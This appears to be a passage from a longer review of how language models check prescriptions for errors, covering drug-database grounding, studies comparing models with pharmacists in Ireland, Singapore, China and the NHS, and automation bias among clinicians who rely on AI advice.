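A check grounded in a drug reference has five steps. The software recognizes the drug's name, converts it to a standard identifier, queries the reference, passes the result to the language model, and shows the answer with a citation. An error at any step carries through to the final answer, which looks the same as a correct one.

A plain lookup table would fail on a note that reads "zocor 40 at night, start clarithro" because, as *MixRx* (2026) points out, such tables need exact spelling and an entry for every synonym and piece of hospital slang. A language model handles shorthand much better, but it may add details the note does not contain. *RxScribe Bench* (2026) tested GPT-5.6, Gemini 3.1 Pro, Claude Opus 5 and a fourth model on Indian outpatient prescriptions. Most of the medication details that the models made up were generic names, which the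 prescriptions never print. So even a strong 2026 model can read a brand name correctly but attach the wrong ingredient, and every later step then checks the wrong drug. It is safer to have the model copy the brand name as written and let RxNorm supply the ingredient.

RxNorm can fail too. *Characterizing Treatment-Context Medication Evidence Across Clinic Notes and Structured EHR Medication History* (2026) notes that an ambiguous name or a gap in the vocabulary can prevent a match even when the software has read the name correctly. *Medication counseling with large language models* (2026) describes an AI assistant that had to match customers' illnesses and medicines to the terms in a database. When several terms matched, it would take the first one, use none, or send the customer's own words, when it should have asked the customer. Sending an unmatched term is the worst of the three, because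 the database returns nothing, which looks the same as finding no problem.

At the query step, the software may miss a relevant passage. The 700 US drug labels in *FDARxBench* (2026) average about 7,700 tokens (words or pieces of words) and 46 passages each, and their sections vary by manufacturer. A search of the Zocor label may return the passage on clarithromycin but leave out the one that limits the Zocor dose for patients taking amlodipine.

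Models usually use the record they receive, so a wrong record will often produce a wrong answer. *MARD* (2026) trained a model to predict the type of an interaction and then replaced the supplied background with text that pointed to a different type. The prediction changed in 63% of cases. It stayed the same in the other 37%, so a correct record may not always override what the model would have answered without it.

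A citation lets a pharmacist check the result if it leads to the right place. *DrugClaw and DrugAudit* (Wang, Li and colleagues, 2026) describes a system, DrugClaw, that attaches a source link, a word-for-word extract and the claim it supports to each piece of evidence. It scored 88.7% for "faithfulness", which measures whether citations lead to the sources accepted for the question. A citation can meet this standard even if the source doesn't support the sentence. The team also generated the test questions from the same databases that DrugClaw queries, which gives it an advantage over systems that search elsewhere. DrugClaw is meant to refuse when it has no evidence, but if its evidence is still insufficient after two rounds, it first tries a web search, which is the step that produced GPT-4o's false alarms.

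### Passages or database records

Most retrieval systems search text by cutting documents into passages and converting each passage into a list of numbers, so that passages with similar meanings get similar numbers. They convert the question in the same way and return the closest passages. This works well for finding the right topic but badly for exact conditions. "Halve the dose if clearance is below 30" and "no change if clearance is above 30" use nearly the same words, but only one applies to the patient. For this reason, Zhu, Zhang and colleagues (2026) argue in *A Hybrid Knowledge-Grounded Framework for Safety and Traceability in Prescription Verification* that similarity search cannot enforce numerical limits.

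A text search also returns the nearest passages even when none are relevant, unless the developer sets a cutoff. A database query for simvastatin and azithromycin returns a record if there is one and nothing otherwise.

Zhu and colleagues' system, PharmGraph-Auditor, uses a language model mainly to plan the check and write the report. The model splits the check into tasks, such as checking a dose or looking for an allergy. Fixed rules then write the database queries, so the model cannot invent fields. Dose limits are stored in tables, and interactions and allergies are stored in a network of linked drugs, ingredients and classes. The program picks the dose rule that best fits the patient, and if a kidney test is missing, it reports the gap instead of guessing. On real hospital prescriptions, the system beat a rule-based checker by 13.4% on F1, a score that combines sensitivity and positive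 predictive value, and it caught more problems than human experts did. Language models also built the database by extracting facts from drug documents. They can make errors in this step too, but each fact is stored with its source text, so a pharmacist can find the mistake.

Models can now query commercial databases in a similar way through the Model Context Protocol, an open standard that lets a model call outside software. The model sends a request, such as an interaction check, and a server fetches the relevant content and returns it as structured data, as Wolters Kluwer (2026) described in January. The company announced such a server for its Medi-Span database in February. First Databank's equivalent, MedProof, became generally available by early April, according to Pennic (2026) in *FDB Launches MedProof MCP to Ground AI Agents in Clinical Drug Knowledge*. Fierce Healthcare's *Wolters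 Kluwer Health pushes deeper into agentic AI to tackle medication workflows* notes that insurers, retail pharmacies and makers of record systems already use Medi-Span widely. A model that calls it therefore gets much the same entries that produce today's alerts.

### ClinicalKey AI compared with LexiDrug

Elsevier's ClinicalKey AI retrieves text from the publisher's medical journals and books and uses a language model to write the answer. *Retrieval-Augmented Generative AI Versus Human-Curated Expert Systems in Drug-Drug Interaction Screening* (2026) compared it with LexiDrug on 280 drug pairs. The two agreed on the mechanism in more than 99% of cases, but agreement was easier because there were only two options: one drug changes the level of the other, or the two drugs' effects combine.

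The two tools disagreed much more about what to do. ClinicalKey AI recommended avoiding 174 of the combinations and changing the treatment in 32, while LexiDrug recommended avoiding 110 and changing the treatment in 108. They differed most on certain cancer pills, such as erlotinib and dasatinib, taken with drugs that suppress stomach acid. Less acid can cut the absorption of these pills by 40% to 60%. ClinicalKey AI tended to advise stopping the acid drug altogether, which may leave a cancer patient with untreated stomach symptoms when changing the treatment would have been enough.

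ClinicalKey AI also rated the evidence as "high" for 85% of the pairs, compared with 23.5% in LexiDrug. According to the study, the software treats publication in a good journal as good evidence, even when the article describes only a handful of patients. A doctor who reads "high evidence, avoid" can't tell from the screen when this has happened, and the citation may be genuine.

ClinicalKey AI gave more information than LexiDrug, naming alternative drugs for 278 pairs against 150 and risk factors for 278 against 200. But the prompt asked for alternatives, and nobody checked whether they were suitable. The study also used only pairs already known to matter, so it could not detect false alarms on harmless ones. It compared ClinicalKey AI's ratings only with LexiDrug's, so some of the harsher ratings might be right.

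### Katana AI on surgical wards in Ireland

Doctors at Mercy University Hospital in Cork tested Katana AI, a language model made for health care. They used the British National Formulary, the standard British drug reference, to decide which flags were right. In the pilot, Ajeet Singh, Sivakumar and Hennessey, in *Pilot testing of an AI-powered prescribing support tool for identifying drug-drug interactions*, examined 19 patients' lists with 156 medicines. The reference confirmed 47 of Katana AI's 49 flags, 73 of the pharmacists' 81 and 92 of ChatGPT's 142. (The abstract gives 97.9% for Katana AI, but 47 of 49 is 95.9%.)

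The pilot's "accuracy" is positive predictive value, which doesn't count missed interactions. If everyone counted pairs the same way, the lists contained at least 92 interactions, because ChatGPT had 92 confirmed flags. Katana AI would then have found at most 51% of them and the pharmacists at most 79%. The abstract mentions only two missed interactions, which is hard to reconcile with these counts.

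*Improving Drug–Drug Interaction Detection in Surgical Inpatients* (Sivakumar, Ajeet Singh and colleagues, 2026) followed the pilot with a larger study of 39 patients and 293 medicines between September 2025 and February 2026. Of Katana AI's 125 flags, 117 (93.6%) were right, compared with 85.9% for pharmacists and a much lower share for ChatGPT. The difference between Katana AI and the pharmacists was barely statistically significant (p = 0.041). Katana AI took 32 seconds per patient and the pharmacists nearly four minutes. Like the pilot, the study scored each method by the share of its flags that were right, so a tool could score well by flagging only the obvious pairs. All three pilot authors also worked on the larger study. They declared no funding and no conflicts of interest for the pilot, but the larger study's abstract has no declaration of interests. Neither abstract names Katana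 AI's developer.

### Interactions that nobody asks about

All of these tests asked directly about interactions, but in a real consultation, a patient may mention a drug in passing while describing a cough. *RxSafeBench* (Zhao, Xu and colleagues, 2025) simulated consultations of this kind, using 1,380 test cases drawn from a database with 28,781 interactions. After each conversation, a model chose between a drug unrelated to the symptoms, one that treated them but interacted with something the patient took, and the safe choice.

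The eight models averaged 28.2%, below the 33% expected from guessing, and the best, DeepSeek-R1, reached 38.1%. None had a reference to consult, and all are now old. They averaged 44.2% when the danger was a contraindication, such as a heart condition that rules out a drug. Zhao and colleagues conclude that models struggle when a risk is implied. That is plausible, but they compared two kinds of risk rather than stated and implied versions of the same risk.

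Some answers marked wrong may also have been reasonable, because of a weakness in the answer key. A program accepted a drug as safe if it lacked the particular interaction or contraindication behind the scenario, so the "safe" drug could have had a different one. The training text may be another part of the explanation. According to *Literature Asymmetry between Efficacy and Limits in Drug Knowledge and Language Models* (2026), general writing covers drugs' uses more fully than their limits, and models follow that pattern.

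A database would help here only if it were queried, and a model that controls its own lookups may not run one in a conversation about a cough. The surrounding software could fix this by checking every proposed drug against the patient's whole medication list, whether or not the model requests a check.

### Tests of newer models

Newer models still seem to raise false alarms. In *Evaluating a large language model (ChatGPT-5) for detecting potential drug–drug interactions*, Ceylan, Ekin and colleagues (2026) gave ChatGPT-5 the medication lists of 101 intensive-care patients in Turkey, without a drug reference to consult, and asked only for interactions in categories D and X. It returned 726 alerts, about seven per patient. The interaction checker in UpToDate, a clinical reference service, put only 80 of those pairs (11%) in category D or X and listed no interaction for 349 (48%). ChatGPT-5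 also missed 25 category D interactions. Some of the 349 alerts may be defensible, because the team did not count deliberate combinations, such as two blood pressure drugs, as interactions.

The paper's alert counts are more informative than its headline figures or patient counts. The headline figures, 69.8% sensitivity and 52.4% specificity, show how often ChatGPT-5 and UpToDate agreed on whether an interaction was D or X in 84 patients who each had a serious interaction, not how well interactions were detected. The patient counts conflict, since the median number of interactions per patient cannot be zero if 84 of 101 patients had at least one.

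The study appeared in September 2026 but used the model as it was in September 2025, and OpenAI had released GPT-5.6 by publication. *MedGuardBench* (November 2026) is better designed to catch overcautious checkers because it includes large sets of safe cases alongside the unsafe ones. Models that the researchers trained for the task caught most hazards, as did MedGemma, which has medical training, while general-purpose Qwen models without such training largely failed. Food interactions remained a weak point. Stronger models may also gain less from looking up drug information. In the Singapore study covered in the next section, retrieval did not help the best model.

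### What grounding can guarantee

A developer can guarantee that a warning matches its source only if the software copies the severity and advice directly from the database record to the screen and the model adds nothing but an explanation. ClinicalKey AI has the model assign the severity itself, so "change the treatment" could become "avoid". If the software runs the queries instead of the model, the developer can also guarantee that every pair of drugs is queried.

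A language model that uses a drug reference still has the limits of rule-based checks. The medication list may be incomplete, the reference may have no entry for a harmful pair of drugs, and a correct warning may not matter for a particular patient.

If the database alone decides what to flag, doctors get the same warnings as before with better explanations. To reduce alert fatigue, the model has to withhold some warnings, and a drug database rarely contains a record that justifies withholding one. Sometimes the model can cite the patient's chart, such as a note that she took both drugs last year without trouble. Otherwise the model withholds the warning on its own judgment, and a pharmacist has no source to check.

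## Pharmacists working with a language model in Singapore and China

A hospital can have a pharmacist review a language model's output and decide what to act on, so that the model doesn't withhold warnings on its own. This helps only if the pharmacist can tell the model's good suggestions from its bad ones and still looks for problems it missed. Research teams in Singapore and China have tested this by having pharmacists review prescriptions with and without a model's notes.

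### Ninety-one planted errors

*Large language model as clinical decision support system augments medication safety* (Ong, Jin and colleagues, 2025) describes a study in Singapore that used 40 invented cases from 16 specialties. Each case had a clinical note and typically 13 medication orders. The team planted 91 errors, adapted from hospital records of mistakes that pharmacists had caught or reported. A panel of senior pharmacists and physicians judged that 29 of the errors could cause serious harm.

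To get credit for catching an error, a reviewer had to name the order, identify the problem and propose an acceptable fix, and the advice could not put the patient at significant risk. This was a harder test than in most of the interaction studies, which only required naming the right pair of drugs.

The team first ran five models on the cases. Claude 3.5 Sonnet, a 2024 model from the AI company Anthropic, found the most errors, 51%, and Google's Gemini Flash found the fewest, 16%. Six pharmacists then worked with Claude's notes. Four had two to five years of experience and two had more than ten. Each reviewed seven or eight cases in an hour and a half with the notes, and a different set without them. The two sessions were at least a day apart and in random order.

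| | Pharmacists alone | Claude 3.5 Sonnet alone | Pharmacists with Claude |
|---|---|---|---|
| Errors found, out of 91 | 46% | 51% | 61% |
| Serious errors found, out of 29 | about 44% | 52% | 66% |
| Flags that pointed to a real error | 52% | 35% | 57% |

(The 44% is worked out from the abstract, which puts the pair at 1.5 times the pharmacists' rate.)

Across all 91 errors, these averages mean that the pharmacists found about 14 more errors with Claude than without it and raised only about three more false alarms. Claude alone raised roughly 86 false alarms. The arrangement depends on pharmacists filtering these out, and they must have rejected at least half.

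However, the difference in mean accuracy between the three arms was not statistically significant (p = 0.38). If the arms were equal, gaps at least this large would appear in about 38% of such experiments. The standard deviation was 21 points for pharmacists working alone and 18 for those working with Claude. If those figures describe the spread between six people, the 15-point gain has a standard error of about 11 points. Pharmacists with Claude caught 19 serious errors, against 15 for Claude alone. The abstract reports the gains without the p-value. A real improvement is plausible, but this study is too small to establish it.

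### Why retrieval did not help the best model

The team also ran each model with retrieval from the hospital's drug monographs and dosing protocols. Four of the five improved. Claude went from 51% to 49%, a difference of about two errors, which suggests that retrieval did not help it.

In an earlier version of the study, *Development and Testing of a Novel Large Language Model-Based Clinical Decision Support* (2024), Ong, Jin and colleagues tested OpenAI's GPT-4 on 61 errors in 23 cases. GPT-4 found 29.5% of the errors without retrieval, 35.5% with a simple retrieval system and 42.6% with a more elaborate one. But the elaborate system raised so many false alarms that the team used the simple one.

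Ong and colleagues suggest two possible reasons for the 2025 result. A model may resist retrieved text that conflicts with its training, and irrelevant passages may get in the way. They also acknowledge that they had few cases. *Rethinking Retrieval-Augmented Generation for Medicine* (Kim, Sohn and colleagues, 2025) supports the idea that irrelevant passages interfere. In that study, 18 medical experts judged the passages that an ordinary retrieval system returned for 200 medical questions. Only 21.8% of the top 16 passages were relevant, and for 31% of the questions none were. When GPT-4o had the passages, the share of its responses that were factually correct fell from 68% to 62%. When the passages lacked a needed fact, the models became more likely to leave it out, even though they had often supplied it from memory.

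Kim and colleagues then improved the search queries and filtered out irrelevant passages. With these changes, most of the nine models they tested did better than without retrieval, but the gain was smaller for better models, and the two best gained nothing. The Singapore result fits this pattern, though the comparison is rough because the Singapore library held only drug documents indexed by drug name and probably returned fewer irrelevant passages. Even so, it returned 50 passages at a time, and a strong model already knows most of what a standard monograph contains.

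Even a strong model has no information on how a particular hospital has chosen to dose a drug. Retrieval should help with this, and the Singapore pharmacists had trouble with doses.

### Worse on doses

The pharmacists found 43% of the dosage errors with Claude's notes and 52% without them. Dosage errors were the most common kind in the cases, and the only kind on which the pharmacists did worse with the notes.

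Ong and colleagues point out that dosing varies between regions and hospitals, while Claude learned from general text that is uncurated and not always current. The pharmacists had the hospital's protocols available in both arms, so if this explanation is right, they relied on a fluent note when they could have checked the protocols. The paper compares this with earlier findings that wrong AI predictions made radiologists less accurate.

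The 2024 version makes that explanation less convincing. Its notes came from a system that had the hospital's dosing guidelines, yet pharmacists still did worse on dosage errors when they saw the notes. At the time, the team blamed the format of the monographs, which give some dose adjustments in tables that GPT-4 read poorly. Each explanation could be right for its own model. Chance could also explain a nine-point drop among six pharmacists, though that is less likely because performance fell in the same category in both studies.

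The averages also can't show what happened in each case. Claude may have approved a wrong dose, or it may have left the dose out of its note and the pharmacist assumed the dose was fine. Better dosing data would fix the bad advice, but only a pharmacist who keeps checking would catch what the note leaves out.

### Over-reliance on AI advice

Researchers call both failures automation bias, the tendency to rely on an automated system and discount evidence against it. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) notes that in aviation and in monitoring tasks, people have overlooked problems that a system failed to flag and acted on its incorrect advice.

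The most direct evidence on pharmacists comes from a simpler task, checking photographs of filled pill bottles against reference images. In *Effect of Uncertainty-Aware AI Models on Pharmacists' Reaction Time and Decision-Making* (Lester, Rowell and colleagues, 2025), 30 US pharmacists each did 100 checks alone and 100 with advice from an image-recognition program, which the team had set up to be wrong 21% of the time. Half the pharmacists saw only the program's assessment of features such as color and imprint, and the other half also saw its confidence level.

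When the program wrongly rejected a correct bottle, pharmacists who saw only the verdict accepted the bottle 81.2% of the time, compared with 94.6% without advice. Those who saw the program's confidence accepted it 86.2% of the time. When the program made the dangerous mistake of approving the wrong pills, pharmacists caught them 76.7% of the time with the verdict alone and 83.3% with the confidence display, compared with 81.2% without advice. The evidence on this mistake is thin because each pharmacist saw only two such bottles. With 15 people per group, the two displays differ by two decisions out of 30.

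These pharmacists did check the program's advice. Tsai, Kim and colleagues (2025), in *Effect of Artificial Intelligence Helpfulness and Uncertainty on Cognitive Interactions with Pharmacists*, tracked their eyes during the same experiment and found that they looked longer at the original images when the advice was bad. Some noticed a conflict, looked again and still followed its advice.

A language model's clinical reasoning is harder for a pharmacist to check than a pill's color, and the trials of language model advice come from doctors making diagnoses. *Automation Bias in Large Language Model Assisted Diagnostic Reasoning Among AI-Trained Physicians* reports a 2025 trial with 44 physicians in Pakistan, all of whom had taken a 20-hour course that included how to evaluate AI output critically. They worked through six invented cases with optional advice from GPT-4o, which about 70% of them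 consulted, according to NEJM Clinician. Those offered correct advice scored 84.9%, and those whose advice contained planted errors in three cases scored 73.3%. The trial had no group without AI, so part of the gap may come from correct advice helping the first group rather than errors misleading the second.

Citations are the usual safeguard, but they can make people more likely to accept a model's wrong answer. In *Large language models improve physician accuracy but lead to false reliance* (Chanda, Wies and colleagues, 2026), 46 physicians answered dermatology questions, then saw a model's answer with its sources and decided whether to change their own. Accuracy rose from 70.8% to 82.6%, as the physicians corrected 110 wrong answers and changed 23 right answers to wrong ones. When a physician had the right answer and the model a wrong one, the physician kept the right answer in 23 of 25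 cases if the cited sources did not seem to support the model, but in only 8 of 23 if a source did. The counts are small, and the physicians themselves judged whether a source was supportive, so those who found the model persuasive may have read its sources more generously. Still, a pharmacist faces much the same risk when reading a genuine extract from a drug label that applies to a different kind of patient.

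Experience only partly protects people from following wrong AI suggestions. The review *Augmentation or erosion?* describes an experiment with 27 radiologists who received suggestions that they believed came from an AI product. On mammograms with a wrong suggestion, accuracy fell from 79.7% to 19.8% among inexperienced readers and from 82.3% to 45.5% among very experienced ones. The first ten suggestions had all been correct, which probably led the readers to trust the rest. Pharmacists would develop the same habit over months of working with a good model.

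A trial supports one remedy for automation bias. In *Mitigating Automation Bias in Physician-LLM Diagnostic Reasoning Using Behavioral Nudges*, 72 physicians received advice from ChatGPT-5.1 that was wrong in three of six cases. Half of them saw the model's general accuracy score and, for each answer, a traffic light based on ratings from three other models. They scored 7.6 points higher than the rest (confidence interval 1.4 to 13.9). For prescriptions, the traffic light would need to be accurate about doses, and other models trained on the same general text might share Claude's weakness on local protocols.

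### Real outpatient prescriptions in China

Liu, Ding and colleagues (2026), in *Locally Deployed Large Language Models for AI-Assisted Outpatient Prescription Review*, used real prescriptions and a much smaller model. They ran Alibaba's Qwen3-14B, which anyone can download, on a server inside a teaching hospital, so no patient data left the hospital's network. The software used each drug's code, rather than similarity search, to find the matching package insert among 583 entries, then copied the relevant sections into the prompt. Pharmacists manually reviewed any drug without an entry.

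The exact lookup cut the number of prescriptions on which the model made a false statement from 42 to 10. Eight of the remaining ten false statements were about interactions, mostly on prescriptions with more than two drugs.

The test set was a random sample of 213 outpatient prescriptions from October and November 2025, with a median of two drugs each. Two pharmacists with one to two years of experience split them into two batches. Each reviewed one batch alone and the other with the model's alerts, two weeks apart. Experts who had not seen these reviews judged 62 of the prescriptions inappropriate.

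| | Pharmacist alone | Qwen3-14B alone | Pharmacist with the model |
|---|---|---|---|
| Inappropriate prescriptions caught, out of 62 | 34 | 62 | 61 |
| Appropriate prescriptions flagged, out of 151 | 9 | 15 | 5 |
| Overall accuracy | 82.6% | 93.0% | 97.2% |
| Average time per prescription | 2.33 minutes | 15 to 30 seconds, run beforehand | 1.12 minutes |

The gain in accuracy was statistically significant (p < 0.001), unlike the gain in Singapore, which Liu and colleagues mistakenly describe as significant. But the test treats the 213 prescriptions as the sample, although only two people reviewed them. Both were beginners who missed nearly half the problems on their own, so experienced pharmacists would probably gain less.

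The problems were also simpler than those in Singapore. In 51 of the 62 prescriptions, a drug did not match the diagnosis, though in some of these the doctor may have had a good reason and failed to write it down. None of the 213 contained a clinically significant interaction, so the study can't show whether the model would catch one.

In China, the result for dosage errors was the opposite of Singapore's. The pharmacists caught 5 of 11 alone and all 11 with the model. One likely reason is that the model could use the package insert, which is the legally binding reference in China. The software also had no kidney tests or medication history, so a dose counted as wrong only if it broke the printed rule for that kind of patient. A Singapore case might require the reviewer to combine a kidney result with a separate hospital protocol.

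The study has a small, rather encouraging result on over-reliance. The pharmacists accepted 5 of the model's 15 false alarms. The experts later reviewed flagged prescriptions that they had originally judged appropriate, and decided that three were inappropriate after all. The pharmacists had flagged all three both with and without the model. Excluding those three, the pharmacists accepted 2 of 12 false alarms, although the experts knew during the second review that someone had flagged the prescriptions.

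The study could not test whether pharmacists overlook errors the model misses, because the model caught all 62 inappropriate prescriptions. Liu and colleagues warn that busy pharmacists may skim prescriptions that have no alert, and some of the time saved in the study may already come from skimming. The alerts would also be less reliable where inappropriate prescriptions are rarer. About 80% of alerts were right in this sample, where 29% of prescriptions were inappropriate, but the team estimates that only 35% would be right if 5% of prescriptions were inappropriate.

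### Models and pharmacists on the same exam

*Human-Level and Beyond* (Yang, Bian and colleagues, 2025) compares language models and pharmacists working separately. It uses RxBench, a set of 2,259 prescription review questions from Chinese pharmacist training textbooks. Yang, Bian and colleagues ran 18 models on RxBench, most of them from late 2024 and the first half of 2025, and gave 100 of the questions to 27 pharmacists from three hospitals.

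On 51 single-choice questions, xAI's Grok-4 got 94% right. The most senior pharmacists averaged 90% and the most junior 83%, so the best model beat the best group by two questions. On ten questions with several correct options, the top model got eight fully right and the pharmacists got about two. The pharmacists had two hours for all 100 questions, or 72 seconds each, and could not look anything up. These limits handicap models much less than people, and the models may have been trained on the textbooks.

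Scores were low on the 39 short-answer questions, which most resemble the real job. A reviewer had to read a prescription, name the type of error and propose a fix. Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro averaged 0.43 out of 1, the most senior pharmacists 0.32 and the most junior 0.25. An answer scored zero if it put the error in the wrong one of 14 categories, even if the pharmacist had seen the problem. Yang and colleagues also trained a mid-ranking model, Qwen3-32B, on about 2,500 similar cases, and it then ranked first among the models on short answers. The training cases came from the same kind of textbook as the test, so this result shows how much the format matters.

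*Performance of large language models in prescription review* (Huang, Sun and Liu, 2026), a later comparison, tested five chatbots on 100 prescriptions from a Chinese pharmacist competition in April 2026. Moonshot's Kimi K2 found 70% of the 270 problems, and ChatGPT came last with 45%. The ChatGPT version was GPT-4o mini, a small model from 2024, so its score is weak evidence of how well OpenAI's best model would do. The main score did not count false alarms, and no chatbot had the prescribing hospital's records.

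### What invented cases can show about wards

Researchers know which errors they planted in an invented case, so they can count the ones everyone missed, which they can't do on a ward. They can also test rare and dangerous mistakes without putting a patient at risk.

Poor results on invented cases are more likely to hold on hospital wards than good results are. The Singapore cases put the relevant facts into one written note, so a model that missed half the errors there would be unlikely to do better with a record scattered across several systems. The cases also overstate how many errors reviewers would catch in practice, because the team adapted them from mistakes that pharmacists had caught or reported, and mistakes that nobody notices are never recorded.

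The false alarm results apply least well to real wards, because errors are rarer there. The Singapore cases had about 17 errors per 100 orders, nearly twice the rate in English hospitals. If Claude raised as many false alarms on a ward with half the errors, about 21% of its flags would be right, down from 35%.

The pharmacists in Singapore also knew that they were in a study, and they had at most eight charts to review. A ward pharmacist may review forty or more in a day, with interruptions. The study did not test whether doctors would accept the pharmacists' changes, as they must before an error is corrected.

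Hospitals in Singapore are only beginning to collect that kind of evidence. Another public hospital group has built four AI tools for its pharmacists, all still proofs of concept, according to GovInsider's *Singapore's public healthcare cluster built four pharmacy AI tools in nine months*. One, MedTriage, has funding and is due on the wards in 2027.

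## Medication reviews on real patient records in the NHS

Each Singapore case gave the patient's details in one note, but in English general practice those details may be scattered over decades of entries. In the records that Normand and colleagues used, the average adult had about 1,000 entries, with some dating back to 1976.

The NHS asks pharmacists and doctors to go through patient records in structured medication reviews, which cover everything a patient takes and are meant for the people most at risk from their drugs. It doesn't have enough staff to meet its targets for these reviews. Normand and colleagues tested whether gpt-oss-120b could do them, and a clinician marked its results.

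### What the model received

The team worked in a secure research environment with the records of 2,125,549 adults in Cheshire and Merseyside. Software combined each patient's coded entries, such as diagnoses, prescriptions, test results and hospital stays, into one chronological document. The model received the document once and had to list the problems, cite evidence and propose an action. It could not look up a drug or ask for a missing test result. The records had no free-text consultation notes, though a few prescriptions included short comments.

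The team first checked whether codes in the patient records could serve as the correct answers. Medication changed within three months for 30.8% of patients whose review was coded as finding a problem and 30.2% of those whose review was coded as finding none. The first rate should have been clearly higher if the codes were reliable, so one clinician with expertise in medication safety judged every case instead.

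The 300 patients came from a test group of 200,000. A hundred had matched at least one of ten prescribing safety rules, such as the rule against giving a beta-blocker to someone with asthma. Another hundred matched no rule but were similar to the first hundred in age, sex, number of prescriptions and contact with their doctor. For the last hundred, who also matched no rule, the team chose 50 patients the model had flagged and 50 it had not. The team then dropped 23 patients with poor data, leaving 277. The clinician found a problem that needed action in 206 of these (74.4%), far more than a practice would see among its patients as a whole.

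### Three levels of scoring

| What the clinician judged | Patients counted | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Level 1: did the model flag a patient who had a problem? | 206 | 206 flagged |
| Level 1: did it leave a patient without a problem alone? | 71 | 59 left alone, 12 flagged |
| Level 2: did it find all the problems and add no false ones? | 206 | 121 fully right, 85 partly right |
| Level 3: was the proposed action right? | 121 | 71 right, 46 partly right, 4 wrong |

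Of the 206 patients with a problem, the model passed level 2 for 121, and only those were assessed at level 3. The pass rate was 58.7% at both levels, so the model got everything right for 71 of the 206, or about one in three. The headline figure of 46.9% (130 of 277) is higher because it also includes 59 patients for whom the model correctly advised doing nothing. That figure would rise if a smaller share of the patients had problems, even if the model's advice were no better.

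The scoring is strict, and the team did not count the proposed action for any of the 85 patients the model got partly right. For 28 of them, everything the model flagged was correct but it missed something. For the other 57, it flagged a mixture of real and false problems. The median list in these mixed cases was three-fifths right, and a pharmacist could still get some use from that.

The model did much better on problems that fixed rules describe. Among 52 patients for whom the clinician agreed that a safety rule had flagged a real problem, the model identified that problem in 43 and proposed the right action in 40. But rule-based software already finds these problems. The model also did worse on patients with more complicated cases. On a scale from 0 to 1 that gives partial credit, it averaged 0.83 for people on up to four medicines and 0.65 for people on 15 or more, who have the most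 to gain from a review.

### Five causes of failure

Normand and colleagues found 178 failures in 148 patients and sorted them by cause. The largest group, with 51, is overconfidence, which mostly means that the model recommended a change before anyone had found out enough to justify it. One patient took methotrexate, a specialist drug, for a rheumatic disease, along with the anti-inflammatory painkiller naproxen. The two interact, and the model recognized this. But it advised withholding the methotrexate, which could bring back a serious illness, when the right step was to ask the specialist first. (The paper's appendix describes the same case a little differently, with the pause lasting until the patient had received advice about drinking less alcohol.)

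The only failure that a clinician rated as potentially severe also belongs to this group. A 76-year-old woman with heart failure was taking verapamil, which can make heart failure worse. The model advised stopping it immediately, but she also had atrial fibrillation and was taking the verapamil to control her heart rate. The prompt may have contributed to this failure, because it demanded specific, decisive instructions and its sample of a correct answer began "Stop verapamil immediately", in that case because of a clash with a beta-blocker. Normand and colleagues demanded decisiveness so that the model would not simply tell everyone to seek medical advice, and they acknowledge that this may have encouraged overconfidence.

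In 49 failures, the model applied a standard guideline that did not suit the patient. For example, a frail 80-year-old woman with heart and kidney disease had stopped taking aspirin, a statin and two heart drugs nine months earlier. The model listed all four as omissions and recommended restarting them. The clinician thought stopping them had been appropriate end-of-life planning. The model made this error even though the prompt had told it to consider end-of-life care and to leave missing preventive drugs alone in very frail patients.

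The same group includes a 68-year-old man who was taking 5 milligrams of apixaban twice a day and had slightly high creatinine. The model recommended the lower dose. As with the invented patient at the start, that dose requires two of the three criteria, and he met only one. Following the advice would have weakened his protection against stroke.

Another 30 failures occurred because the model misunderstood how British health care works. A 56-year-old woman was prescribed ramipril, a blood pressure drug, in tablets of 2.5 and 1.25 milligrams because her doctor wanted her to take 3.75 milligrams a day and no single tablet contains that dose. The model called the prescriptions duplicates and advised stopping the smaller tablet, although the prompt stated that doctors often combine strengths. For a woman with type 1 diabetes, the model urgently recommended starting insulin because her record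 listed none. People with this disease cannot live without insulin, so she must have been getting it from a hospital clinic, whose prescriptions don't appear in the general practice record.

In 23 cases the model's goal was right but its method was unsafe, which the paper calls process blindness. A 76-year-old woman with memory problems and constipation was taking amitriptyline, a drug that can worsen both. The model correctly recommended that she come off it, but told her to stop at once when she needed to reduce the dose over several weeks. It also advised a woman whose weight made her contraceptive pill less reliable to stop the pill before discussing alternatives.

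The remaining 25 failures were factual errors. In one patient's review the model treated Monomil XL, a brand of the angina drug isosorbide mononitrate, as containing clopidogrel, which prevents clots. In another it called Monomil XL a calcium channel blocker, and in a third an opioid. Each mistake can produce a false warning about duplication or an interaction, and a reader who doesn't know the brand would have no reason to doubt the warning.

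The boundaries between these groups are loose. Normand and colleagues put 42 cases of acting without enough information under overconfidence and 12 more under process blindness. If combined, these 54 cases would be the largest group.

The clinician who rated the failures judged that 48.3% would have caused no harm, 43.5% mild harm and 7.5% moderate harm if someone had followed the model's advice without checking it. The patients were mostly on long-term treatment, where a bad change is often reversible. The same mistakes with emergency drugs could do much more harm.

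### Which failures a database lookup would fix

Five of the 25 factual errors were about what Monomil XL contains, which a lookup in the NHS dictionary of medicines would settle. Eleven more involved wrong guideline thresholds, such as a maximum dose of citalopram that was half the real one for the patient's age, and a current reference would correct most of those. Even if lookups fixed all 25, they would remove only 14% of the failures. Normand and colleagues put the ratio of contextual to factual errors at six to one, and therefore argue that researchers put too much effort into adding medical knowledge and too little into helping models apply it.

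That ratio depends on how one classifies the cases. The apixaban error counts as contextual, but a database that stored the two-of-three rule would have caught it. A list of tablet strengths would have caught another error, in which the model recommended replacing two perindopril tablets with a 6-milligram tablet that doesn't exist. The paper attributes the 30 misunderstandings of British practice to "a gap in base knowledge". Counting them as knowledge errors would lower the ratio to about two contextual errors for every knowledge error.

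*LiveMedBench* (Yan, Ji and colleagues, 2026), a larger test of newer models, has the same difficulty. It ran 38 models on 2,756 real cases from online medical forums where verified doctors had replied. The best, OpenAI's GPT-5.2, scored 39.2%. The team attributes 35% to 48% of the failures to tailoring medical knowledge poorly to the patient. But it also reports that retrieval recovered much of the lost performance, and concludes that the failures came from gaps in knowledge. Both findings can be true only if some apparent errors of judgment are really missing facts, as with the ramipril tablets.

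Resolving the methotrexate case required information about how active the patient's disease was and what the rheumatologist thought, which no drug reference could have supplied. Normand and colleagues suggest letting models request more information, which their own system could not do.

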